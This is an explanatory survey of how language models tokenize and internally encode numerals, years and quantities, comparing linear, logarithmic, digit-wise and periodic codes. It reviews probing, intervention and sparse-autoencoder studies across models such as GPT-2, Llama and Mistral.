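# How language models encode numbers, years and durations

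## Background: how a number enters a language model and how its encoding is tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on very large amounts of text that includes many numbers, such as prices, ages, page numbers, dates and telephone numbers. The network computes only with vectors, which are lists of coordinates, so each number in the text must first become one or more vectors. Researchers who study number encoding try to find out what information those vectors contain. The vector for 42 could represent its value as a position along a line, or it could represent the digits 4 and 2. It could also be a label that distinguishes 42 from other words but contains no arithmetic information.

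The digits 1987 can stand for a year, a quantity of bricks or a room number, and a model that predicts text well has some reason to treat these uses differently. It is an open question whether models have separate internal features for them, or whether the apparent separation comes from how software splits the text and how researchers take their measurements. Answering this question means following a numeral (the written form of a number, as opposed to its value) from the text into the network, and 1987 is a convenient example.

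### From text to hidden state

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table, as Meister describes in *TokEval* (2026). The tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives a small example with a vocabulary of 65 characters and a table of 65 rows, where each token's number identifies its row. The vectors in such a table have no built-in relation to one another, so if those for 1987 and 1988 end up close together, it is because of training.

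The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector per token position, called that position's hidden state. In the GPT and Llama families, a hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so it matters a good deal where the tokenizer splits the text.

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters, adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). Without special rules for numbers, it gives frequent numerals their own token and splits the rest into several tokens, as in OpenAI's GPT-2. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) plotted how GPT-2's tokenizer treats the first 10,000 integers and found 916 with their own token,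 including every integer up to 521 and every year from 1930 to 2020, so GPT-2 receives 1987 as one token. This evidence comes from one researcher's plot rather than OpenAI's documentation, but Singh and Strouse found similar irregularities in GPT-3's tokenizer, where 710 has its own token and 711 does not.

Later developers mostly set a rule for splitting numbers. According to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, Meta's Llama 2 splits all numbers into individual digits, so 1987 becomes four tokens. For Llama 3, the pattern in the documentation of PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* allows at most three digits per piece. *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes the splitting as greedy, from left to right, so 1987 becomes 198 and 7.

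| Tokenizer | Rule for digits | 1987 | 2249 | 2250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none; frequent strings stay whole | 1987 | 2 · 249 | 22 · 50 |
| Llama 2 | one digit per token | 1 · 9 · 8 · 7 | 2 · 2 · 4 · 9 | 2 · 2 · 5 · 0 |
| Llama 3 | up to three digits, from the left | 198 · 7 | 224 · 9 | 225 · 0 |

Some recent models use single-digit tokens, so *Number Cookbook*'s claim that all the latest models use three-digit tokens is too broad. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) and *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) both list Alibaba's Qwen models as single-digit. According to a comment in the code library *tiktoken 3.5.1* on docs.rs, the Qwen 2 pattern matches GPT-4's except that it takes one digit at a time. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) illustrates single-digit splitting with the year 2025, which becomes 2, 0, 2, 5. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*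 (October 2026) documents the same choice. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the numeral 9 takes two tokens in Mistral and Phi because a token for a leading space comes first, so 1987 would take five.

Llama 3 splits 1987 into the tokens 198 and 7, which complicates the study of how it encodes years. All ten years from 1980 to 1989 start with 198, so the decade has its own token even before training. At that token's position, the hidden state can reflect the decade but not the year, because the 7 comes later. At the 7, the layers have to bring in the decade from the previous position. The same 198 token also appears in "198 kilograms".

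Punctuation can also change how a number is tokenized. A writer may put a comma in the quantity 1,987 but never in the year 1987, and the comma splits the quantity into 1, the comma and 987. A quantity and a year with the same four digits can therefore enter the model as different tokens, so a difference between their hidden states may come from tokenization rather than meaning. Singh and Strouse used commas to regroup digits, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Tokenizers can also split compact dates across the boundaries of year, month and day. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which some tokenizers split into 202, 503 and 12.

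### Codes a model could use

Five candidate codes recur in the literature. They differ in which numbers end up near which.

- On a line, one direction in the hidden-state space carries the value itself. 1987 lies halfway between 1974 and 2000, and the step from 7 to 8 is as long as the step from 1987 to 1988.
- On a logarithmic line, equal ratios take equal steps. The distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 100 to 200, and large numbers crowd together. The idea comes from psychology: Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, recounts the evidence that human beings have an approximate number sense with this shape.
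- With separate digits, the hidden state has one part for the thousands, one for the hundreds and so on. Changing 1987 to 1887 alters only the hundreds part.
- Periodic features, also called Fourier features, repeat as the number grows. A feature with period T places the number n on a circle at the point (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T). With T = 10, the numbers 7, 1977 and 1987 all fall on the same spot.
- With one unit per numeral, 1987 has a direction of its own, and 1988 is no nearer to it than 1066 is.

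A period-10 feature and a code for the last digit both give 1977 and 1987 the same value, but they differ in which digits they place close together. The period-10 feature places the ten digits 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0, so 1989 and 1990 are neighbours. In a plain digit code, the digits are separate symbols, and 9 is no closer to 0 than to 4. A circle with period 1,000 gives every integer from 0 to 999 a distinct position, but consecutive integers are only 0.36 degrees apart and a little noise blurs them, so a model that needs exact values would benefit from short periods as well. A network could also combine codes, for instance a line for rough size with circles for the final digits.

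### Reading a code with a probe

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to recover some property from hidden states. The simplest is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state h by a weight and adds the results: ŷ = w·h + b, where ŷ is the predicted number and least squares fixes w and b. Its usual score is R squared,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0.

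A probe can have a high R squared without recovering the exact number. On the years 1900 to 1999, a probe that recovered only the decade, answering 1984.5 for every year in the 1980s, would have an R squared of 0.99. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the first token of the year alone would be enough for that score. The same R squared also allows larger errors on a wider range. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 3 years on a single century, and of about 29 on the integers from 0 to 999. A high R squared on a wide range is therefore good evidence that the model encodes the order of the numbers, but weak evidence that it encodes their exact values.

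Periodic features need a different probe, because a linear probe fitted to steady growth will miss a quantity that keeps returning to its starting point. A circular probe maps the hidden state to a point on a plane and reads the answer from the point's angle. For period 10, the target for 1987 is 252 degrees, or seven tenths of a turn. If the point is at 260 degrees, the answer still rounds to 7. This gives only the remainder after division by ten, so recovering the whole number requires several circles with different periods or another source for the higher digits.

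Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a sinusoidal probe that is closely related to the circular probe. It compresses a token's vector to 100 coordinates, compares the result with a fixed table of sines and cosines for every integer from 0 to 999, and picks the best match. They compared it with a linear probe, a logarithmic one, and one that assumed binary digits. The choice of probe mattered a great deal, so claims that a model lacks a number deserve caution when they rest only on a linear probe.

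A probe can also seem to find information that the model doesn't encode. A hidden state in a mid-sized model has about 4,000 coordinates, so a linear probe has about 4,000 weights. With only a thousand numerals to train on, it can generally fit any labels, even meaningless ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on numbers it wasn't trained on. Holding out sentences is not enough, because a probe trained on 1987 in one sentence can recognise the token in another and repeat the stored answer. Kadlčík and colleagues had to hold out numbers because they probed the embedding table, where each numeral has a single vector. They divided the numbers into twenty parts and tested each part with a probe that hadn't been trained on it. For years, holding out a whole decade would be stricter, because a probe trained on 1986 and 1988 can guess 1987 by interpolation.

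A second control is to shuffle the labels. The experimenter pairs each vector with another number's value and retrains the probe, which should then fail. If it still succeeds, its success comes from the probe's own ability to fit the data rather than from how the vectors encode numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues required their probes to score zero on shuffled embeddings and on random vectors.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the information was present before the model did any processing. Static word vectors test for this. These older representations give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text, with no layers and no adjustment for context. Because "1987" often appears near "1988" and names from the period, even static vectors may put years roughly in order. If a probe does as well on them as on a language model's hidden states, the ordering reflects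 word statistics and is little evidence of what the larger model adds.

### Present or in use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The hidden state at a token usually preserves the token's identity, from which a probe can derive many properties that later layers may never use. Similarly, a reader could work out the number of letters in each word of a sentence, but doesn't need to count them to understand it.

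Showing that a model uses an encoding requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the hidden state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a model completes "She was born in 1987, so in 2000 she turned" with 13. If the experimenter shifts the hidden state along the supposed year direction until the probe reads 1985, the answer should become 15. A shift of the same length in a random direction should not have that effect. If the answer stays 13, the model may not use the year direction, or the shift may have been too crude. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention of this type on days of the week in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They moved hidden states step by step from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

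### Dictionaries, curves and tiles

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a trained dictionary that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed direction and an activation, a number that is zero on most tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the usual form. For a hidden state x, latent i has the activation

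fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The dictionary then rebuilds the hidden state as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's direction and c a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which applies to every active latent and is weighted by λ. Some versions replace this penalty with a cap on the number of latents that may be active at once.

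Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. The dictionaries could have missed a number code in the remaining variance, which was up to 35%. The team trusted a latent's label only if the concept was reliably present in the text when the latent was active, and if changing the activation changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

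Ordered quantities pose a difficulty for the method itself. Hidden states for successive years may lie along a curve. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold, though Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". A dictionary can capture a manifold with a few latents that are active along its whole length, or it can tile the manifold with many latents, each active on one stretch. Tiling keeps few latents active on any one token, which lowers the sparsity penalty. So a latent that responds to 1980 through 1989 could mean that the model represents the eighties as a unit. It could equally be one tile on a smooth curve that isn't divided into decades, and its edges would move if someone trained a larger dictionary.

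### Similarity and two kinds of distance

A researcher can build a similarity matrix without first assuming how the model encodes numbers, by measuring how alike each pair of numbers is and arranging the results in a grid. The measure may be the angle between two hidden states or the model's own similarity rating. *The Other Mind* (2025) prompted twelve models to rate pairs of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, and took one minus the rating as the distance. Such ratings are model behaviour and do not by themselves show which vectors produced them. In either kind of grid, a smooth band along the diagonal suggests a line, and squares along the diagonal suggest decade blocks, which are groups of years in the same decade that lie closer to one another than to years outside it.

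To interpret the grid, researchers compare it with distances they can calculate. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the number of characters one must change, add or remove to turn one string into the other. Log distance is |log i − log j|, which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

| Pair | Years apart | Edit distance | Log distance (natural) | Tokens in common under Llama 3's rule |
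|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2000 | 1 | 4 | 0.0005 | none |
| 1999 and 1899 | 100 | 1 | 0.0513 | the final 9 |

The two pairs help distinguish closeness in value from similarity in spelling. A model that treats 1999 and 2000 as close is using more than their spelling, but one that treats 1999 and 1899 as closer is probably still matching strings. Most pairs are less helpful. Two years in the same decade, for example, are close in value, differ by one character and, under Llama 3's rule, share a first token, so all three explanations predict the same square in the grid. Years also make it hard to distinguish a logarithmic code from a linear one. The log distance is 0.054 from 1800 to 1900 and 0.051 from 1900 to 2000, so the logarithmic scale is nearly linear over this period. Telling the two codes apart requires a much wider range of numbers than the years of modern history.

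### What would count as a feature family

A feature family is a group of features used for only one kind of number, such as years. The best evidence for one would come from keeping the string fixed and varying its role. A year feature should activate on "in 1987" but not on "1987 bricks" or "room 1987", and suppressing it should make answers about dates worse without affecting arithmetic on the same digits. The feature should also appear in models that tokenize the numeral differently.

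Decade blocks in Llama 3 could come straight from tokenization, because years in the same decade share their first token. Splitting numbers into single digits doesn't fully rule this out, since 1987 and 1988 still begin with the same three tokens. GPT-2 offers a cleaner test, at least between 1930 and 2020, because each of those years is a single token and the network doesn't receive its digits separately. A decade block there would be a real feature of the model, and it would have to come from the training text, where people write about "the eighties" as a unit.

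Evidence against families would include blocks that follow the tokenizer's splits from model to model, latents whose year ranges shift with the size of the dictionary, and a probe for quantities that works unchanged on years and durations. It would also include a difference between years and quantities that disappears once both are written without commas.

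## Whole numbers from 0 to 999: a number line or separate digits

The integers from 0 to 999 are convenient for comparing the ways a model might encode numbers, because each is a single token in Llama 3 and several other model families. The input therefore doesn't show that 374 contains a 7 or comes just before 375. If a model's vectors reflect either fact, the model must have learned it during training. Researchers have found a number line, separate decimal digits and a mixture of waves in such vectors, and have often presented these as competing explanations.

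### Reading the value with a linear probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue for a number line in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They asked Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which both split numbers into single digits, for the sum of two numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They fitted linear probes to the hidden state at each number's last digit, and R squared was high at every layer. More flexible probes, with an intermediate layer of 256 units, had no clear advantage, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode values linearly, or nearly so.

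For numerical stability, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number instead of the number itself. "Linearly" here means that a weighted sum of coordinates gives the logarithm, as on a logarithmic line. All the experiments used the logarithm, so they did not test whether an evenly spaced line would fit as well.

The high R squared also leaves room for large errors. Numbers of 2 to 10 digits span about 30 doublings, and on that range an R squared of 0.99 still allows a typical error of a factor of 1.8. Zhu and colleagues found that the probe came within 1% of the true number less than 50% of the time at every layer.

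In their interventions on Mistral 7B with four-digit sums, adding the probe's direction to the hidden states in layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger in 73% of 1,000 cases. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction affects the answer's size but doesn't show that the model takes an exact value from it.

The paper that argues for a number line also has evidence that the model uses digits separately. In one experiment, the researchers copied hidden states from a run with 9999 into a run on 5678 + 1234, one digit position at a time. The hidden state at a number's second digit contains the value of the first two digits together, so copying it should have turned 56 into 99 if the model used that value. The model instead answered 7,212, which is 5978 + 1234, so only the hundreds digit of 5678 had changed. However, a model with one token per digit has an obvious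 reason to use digits separately.

### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make in addition. On 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that added values with a little noise should instead miss by small amounts. Across 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it was not the last one.

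Such errors could come from the adding procedure rather than the encoding, since people who add column by column make them too. Levy and Geva avoided this problem with a second task, in which the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. If the model placed numbers on a line, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be easiest, because they are at least 100 apart. Llama 3 8B was right on 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% of those that differed in the tens and 92% of those that differed in the hundreds.

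To read digits from the hidden states, Levy and Geva trained a separate circular probe for each digit position. For position i in base b, the probe is a matrix P with two rows. Least squares fits P so that

P h ≈ (cos 2πxᵢ/b, sin 2πxᵢ/b),

where h is the hidden state at the number's last token and xᵢ is the digit. The predicted digit comes from the angle of the resulting point:

x̂ᵢ = (b/2π) · angle(P h).

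In base 10, consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle. For 374, the hundreds probe should return 3 × 36 = 108 degrees, the tens probe 252 degrees and the units probe 144 degrees. Each reading is correct if its error is under 18 degrees. An error of 7 degrees would therefore not change a digit probe's reading, but on a single circle with 2,000 positions, where each step is only 0.18 degrees, it would shift the reading by about 39 positions.

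The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third on, the base-10 probes recovered every digit for 91% of the held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Most other bases stayed below 20%, and the probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. Base 5 did better than the other non-decimal bases, which fits a decimal code, because a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit. Mistral's single-digit tokens may have raised its score, but Llama 3 doesn't split numbers below 1,000 into digits.

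The comparison is a little unequal. A tens probe sees about 180 training examples of each digit, while the whole-value probe has to place numbers it has never seen to within 0.09 degrees. The result shows that digits are easy to read from these hidden states, and it leaves open whether a rough value is there as well. The two can coexist, although they imply different neighbours for 374:

| Number compared with 374 | Distance on an even line | Distance on a logarithmic line | Distance on three digit circles of radius 1 |
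|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.62 |
| 379 | 5 | 0.013 | 2.00 |
| 384 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.62 |
| 474 | 100 | 0.237 | 0.62 |

On the circles 474 is as close to 374 as 375 is, and 379 is farther away than either.

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses the circles. Digits five apart lie on opposite sides of a circle, so reversing the hidden state along the probe's two directions should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around at ten. For example, reversing the tens digit should turn 374 into 324. They tried this at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, for every number from 0 to 999, while the model completed prompts such as "374 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In 47% to 50% of cases it came close, roughly within one step of the intended digit. A linear intervention succeeded less than 1% of the time.

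Levy and Geva compare these rates with the 0.1% chance that a random number would hit the target, but that baseline is too easy to beat. A disturbance that garbled one digit and left the other two alone would hit the target one time in nine, or 11%. The exact matches therefore suggest that the probe's plane holds one digit separately from the others, which is hard to reconcile with a pure number line. The near misses are the evidence that the angle itself matters, since luck would produce them at most about a third of the time. The team also multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the altered hidden states were probably unlike anything the model normally produces.

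### A sum of waves

Kadlčík and colleagues probed numbers in the embedding table, before any layer has processed them. Their sinusoidal probe picks the n from 0 to 999 with the highest score,

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x),

where x is the number's embedding, s(n) is the list of sines and cosines for n, and training sets the two matrices. The probe can name a number that was not in its training set, because s(374) follows from a formula and needs no example of 374. Training only has to find which frequencies the embeddings contain and in which directions.

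For the number 374, waves with periods of 1,000, 100 and 10 have phases of 135, 266 and 144 degrees, respectively. The slowest wave gives the number's rough position, and the two faster ones determine its final digits.

On held-out numbers, the probe was nearly perfect on almost all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models the team examined, and it did better than the linear, logarithmic and binary probes. These scores are not comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues, although Kadlčík and colleagues take them to contradict that work. Here, a prediction counts as accurate only if it is the exact integer. A linear probe with an R squared of 0.99 on this range has a typical error of about 29, so it would predict the exact integer between 1% and 2% of the time.

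The waves are also hard to distinguish from Levy and Geva's digits. For the units, a wave of period 10 is the same as a digit circle. For the tens, a digit circle puts every number from 370 to 379 at 252 degrees, while a wave of period 100 moves from 252 to 284 degrees over those ten numbers. A probe built for either code will therefore detect much of the other.

There is some evidence that models depend on this pattern. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. But four tokens are a very small sample, and OLMo 2 32B is a counterexample. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe reads them poorly, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions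 wrong.

### Do different models share the code?

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, claims that the sinusoidal structure is almost perfectly universal. The team compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of numbers, then correlated the results between models. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens. The team also ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings, and the top 63 were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, so it doesn't confirm a prediction.

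Their probing results are stronger evidence. They built a stricter probe, in which each feature must be a single sine wave with its own frequency, amplitude and phase, and applied it to hidden states instead of embeddings. They took the numbers from ordinary text about times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, and tested the probe on numbers it hadn't been trained on. In six models, accuracy was above 80% at nearly every layer, and most of the exceptions were first or last layers. When they left one intermediate layer out of training, the probe still decoded numbers from it almost perfectly. These results are some evidence against separate codes for timestamps and recipe quantities, though training a probe on one subject and testing it on another would be a harder test.

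For numbers longer than one token, the probe recovered the preceding three-digit piece from the last token's hidden state with 99% accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. Štefánik and colleagues also tested cases where models got a product or quotient wrong, moving the hidden state towards the sinusoidal pattern of the right answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the result shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not how the model would arrive at it.

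"Universal" is too strong for a result from eight models in three families. The team left out models above 30 billion parameters because it lacked the hardware, which excluded OLMo 2 32B, the exception Kadlčík and colleagues had found.

### Periodic spikes and readable remainders

The agreement on frequencies may come from the training text more than from the models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly number embeddings repeat at each period as n runs from 0 to 999. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several language models with other architectures, and static word vectors. The same spikes appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Any models that learn from similar text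 would therefore be expected to share their strongest frequencies.

To test whether the spikes mean anything more, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They then checked whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding, such as the remainder after division by ten, which is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the architecture behind GPT and Llama. It stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

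The explanation is that a spike reflects where groups of numbers are centred and ignores how widely each group spreads. Sort the N = 1,000 numbers into ten groups by last digit and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues prove that

Φ₁₀ = N · tr(S_B),

where Φ₁₀ is the total power at period 10 and its harmonics (5, 10/3 and so on) and tr(S_B) measures how far apart the ten averages lie. If the power is zero, the averages coincide. Logistic regression, the type of probe they used, then has nothing to fit and gives each digit the same probability. Some power at these periods is therefore necessary for a linear readout.

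It is not sufficient, because groups with different averages can still overlap. Fu and colleagues construct an example by writing n = r + 10m, so that 374 has r = 4 and m = 37, and giving each number the one-coordinate embedding

e(n) = A·r + B·m.

With A = 1 and B = 0, every number that ends in 4 lands on the point 4, so the last digit is easy to read. With A = 1 and B = 5, the numbers 374 and 369 both land on 189 (4 + 185 and 9 + 180), so no probe can separate them. But the averages of neighbouring groups are still one unit apart, so the power at period 10 is unchanged, still about four times the power at the neighbouring frequencies. Something similar happened in the LSTM, where the spread within the groups hid the differences between them.

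Fu and colleagues found two kinds of training that lead to separable groups. One is training on ordinary text. They tested which parts of the text matter by corrupting the training data in different ways and retraining the transformer.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 85.4 |
| at most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| at most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
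| windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The spikes remained after all of these changes. The readability of the last digit depended on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Static word vectors made from the same text with the word2vec method scored 29.3, so word statistics account for part of the effect, but a transformer gets much more out of them. Architecture also matters, since adding residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, was enough to make the LSTM's groups separable.

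The other kind of training is addition with numbers too long for one token. A model that adds nine-digit numbers in three-digit pieces has to wrap around at 1,000. If the last pieces are 374 and 846, their sum is 1,220, and the model must write 220 and carry 1. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, this training favors embeddings that distinguish numbers by their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, and the probes for all three became nearly perfect. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, the model never had to wrap around, and the probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, so the periods come from the base used to write the numbers.

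Linear probes on the text-trained transformer scored 96.1 for the remainder after division by 2 and 85.4 for division by 10, but only 63.5 for division by 5. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, but a linear probe has to group numbers ending in 4 with those ending in 9, for example, and it evidently did this poorly. The result looks more like ten separate digit groups than a clean wave of period 5. The pattern isn't general, and small size alone doesn't explain it, because Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for all three divisors in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

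### Poor continuity in text-embedding models

By contrast, Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* that models represent continuous values badly. They tested seven commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. The inputs were decimals with up to 20 places and signed integers of up to 20 digits. A linear probe recovered positive decimals with an R squared of at least 0.95. But if only one quantity changes across the inputs, a single direction should account for nearly all the variation in the vectors. The main direction accounted for between 3% and 36%. On large signed integers, the linear R squared for Google's model fell as low as 0.48.

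In a conference abstract with the same title, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) also plotted the integers from 0 to 1,000. The integers fell in reasonable order along the main direction, but their positions along the next direction varied systematically in a way unrelated to size.

Davies and colleagues treat everything outside the main direction as noise. Even a perfect digit code would fail this test, because it represents the three digits as three circles, which need six coordinates, and no single coordinate follows the number's value. We would therefore expect low percentages if the models used the digits and waves found in the other studies. The failures on long decimals and large signed integers are more informative, but they involve strings of many tokens in models trained for search, so they have little bearing on how Llama 3 encodes 374.

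### Logarithmic spacing

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models crowd large numbers together, as people seem to. They used numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of numbers close to successive powers of ten. Each model had to repeat a number after three examples, in prompts of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=". They projected the hidden states at the last equals sign onto their main direction of variation, using principal component analysis (PCA). They then measured β, the factor by which the gaps between groups grow from one power of ten to the next. An evenly spaced line gives β = 10 and a logarithmic one gives β = 1.

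With PCA, β ranged from 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B to 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model, close to the logarithmic value. Partial least squares, which looks for the direction that best predicts the numbers, gave larger values, but five of the six models still had β between 1.15 and 4.65, well short of 10. Only Mistral 7B, at 14.9 with a large margin of error, showed no compression. These figures suggest that partial least squares also shows the compression in most of the models, although AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA does.

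A bigger problem is that the order could reflect the length of the string, since each group of numbers has about one digit more than the last. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this by repeating the test with random letters in sequences of matching lengths. In Pythia the letter sequences also came out in order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.94 for numbers, and β was almost the same (0.53 against 0.54). Mistral's letters were nearly as well ordered. The main direction explained about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letters, so numbers have more structure. But in these two models, length alone can produce an ordered and compressed line.

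In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences and measured the distance between the hidden states of every pair, in chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At Llama's best layers, the difference between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while the plain difference between the numbers explained 14% to 32%. In both models, the logarithmic measure fit better at all 16 layers he had chosen in advance for the main test.

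Cacioli attributes the logarithmic spacing to efficient coding. A system that must represent common values more finely than rare ones will space them logarithmically if their frequency falls off in the right way. In six million mentions of integers from a web corpus, frequency fell roughly as n to the power −0.77, within the range where the theory predicts logarithmic compression. The spacing may therefore come from the statistics of text, like the spikes at 2, 5 and 10.

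Cacioli also reports that log magnitude explains 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits explains 8% to 15%. But the effect of digit count doesn't show whether the model encodes the individual digits, and his choice of numbers nearly rules out detecting such a code. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, all except the number 15 end in zero, so their position on the units circle hardly changes. He had planned to look for leftover periodic structure only if the smooth models fitted badly, and they fitted well, so he didn't run the test.

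He shifted hidden states along the direction for log magnitude. In early layers, this had 4.1 times the effect of random shifts, but in later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. A clear geometric pattern in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it there.

### The step from one digit to two

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, also by Cacioli, reports a jump in the number line between 9 and 10. He modelled the distance between two numbers as their log distance plus a fixed extra amount if one had a single digit and the other had two. This fitted better than log distance alone in six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The extra amount raised the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at the step from 9 to 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 at the step from 99 to 100. Placing the boundary at 15 instead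 gave no gain, and placing it at 150 gave very little.

A change in the number of tokens can't fully explain the larger jump at 100, because Llama 3 encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each and its gain at 100 was still 0.32. The paper attributes the jump to a rise in token count in all the models, but Llama 3 has no such rise.

Cacioli attributes the jump to the number of digits, but his controls don't rule out a change in the leading digit as the cause. The numbers around 15 all begin with 1, as do those around 150. A jump might therefore appear wherever the leading digit changes, including from 199 to 200, where the number of digits stays the same. We would expect this if the model encodes each digit separately. There was no jump at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures, so a familiar category in language is not enough to produce one.

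An intervention similar to the one on magnitude shifted Llama 3's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence in comparisons by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16. The model seems to use this direction in early layers, even though the jump between one-digit and two-digit numbers is easier to see in later ones.

### Which results conflict

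Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted only logarithms, so their results don't contradict the logarithmic findings. Cacioli nevertheless says they found that a linear target fits better than a logarithmic one. He suggests that the linear and logarithmic findings agree because any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch.

A line and digit circles can also occupy different directions of the same hidden state, as in the helix that other researchers have found in models doing addition. Measuring distances over a wide range of round numbers will reveal the line, while testing exact recovery of held-out numbers will reveal the circles. Even the same method can give seemingly conflicting results at different layers. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the main direction at layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B ordered numbers poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.41, but they had picked that layer because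 one direction explained the most variation there. Partial least squares at layer 4 of the same model gave 0.93.

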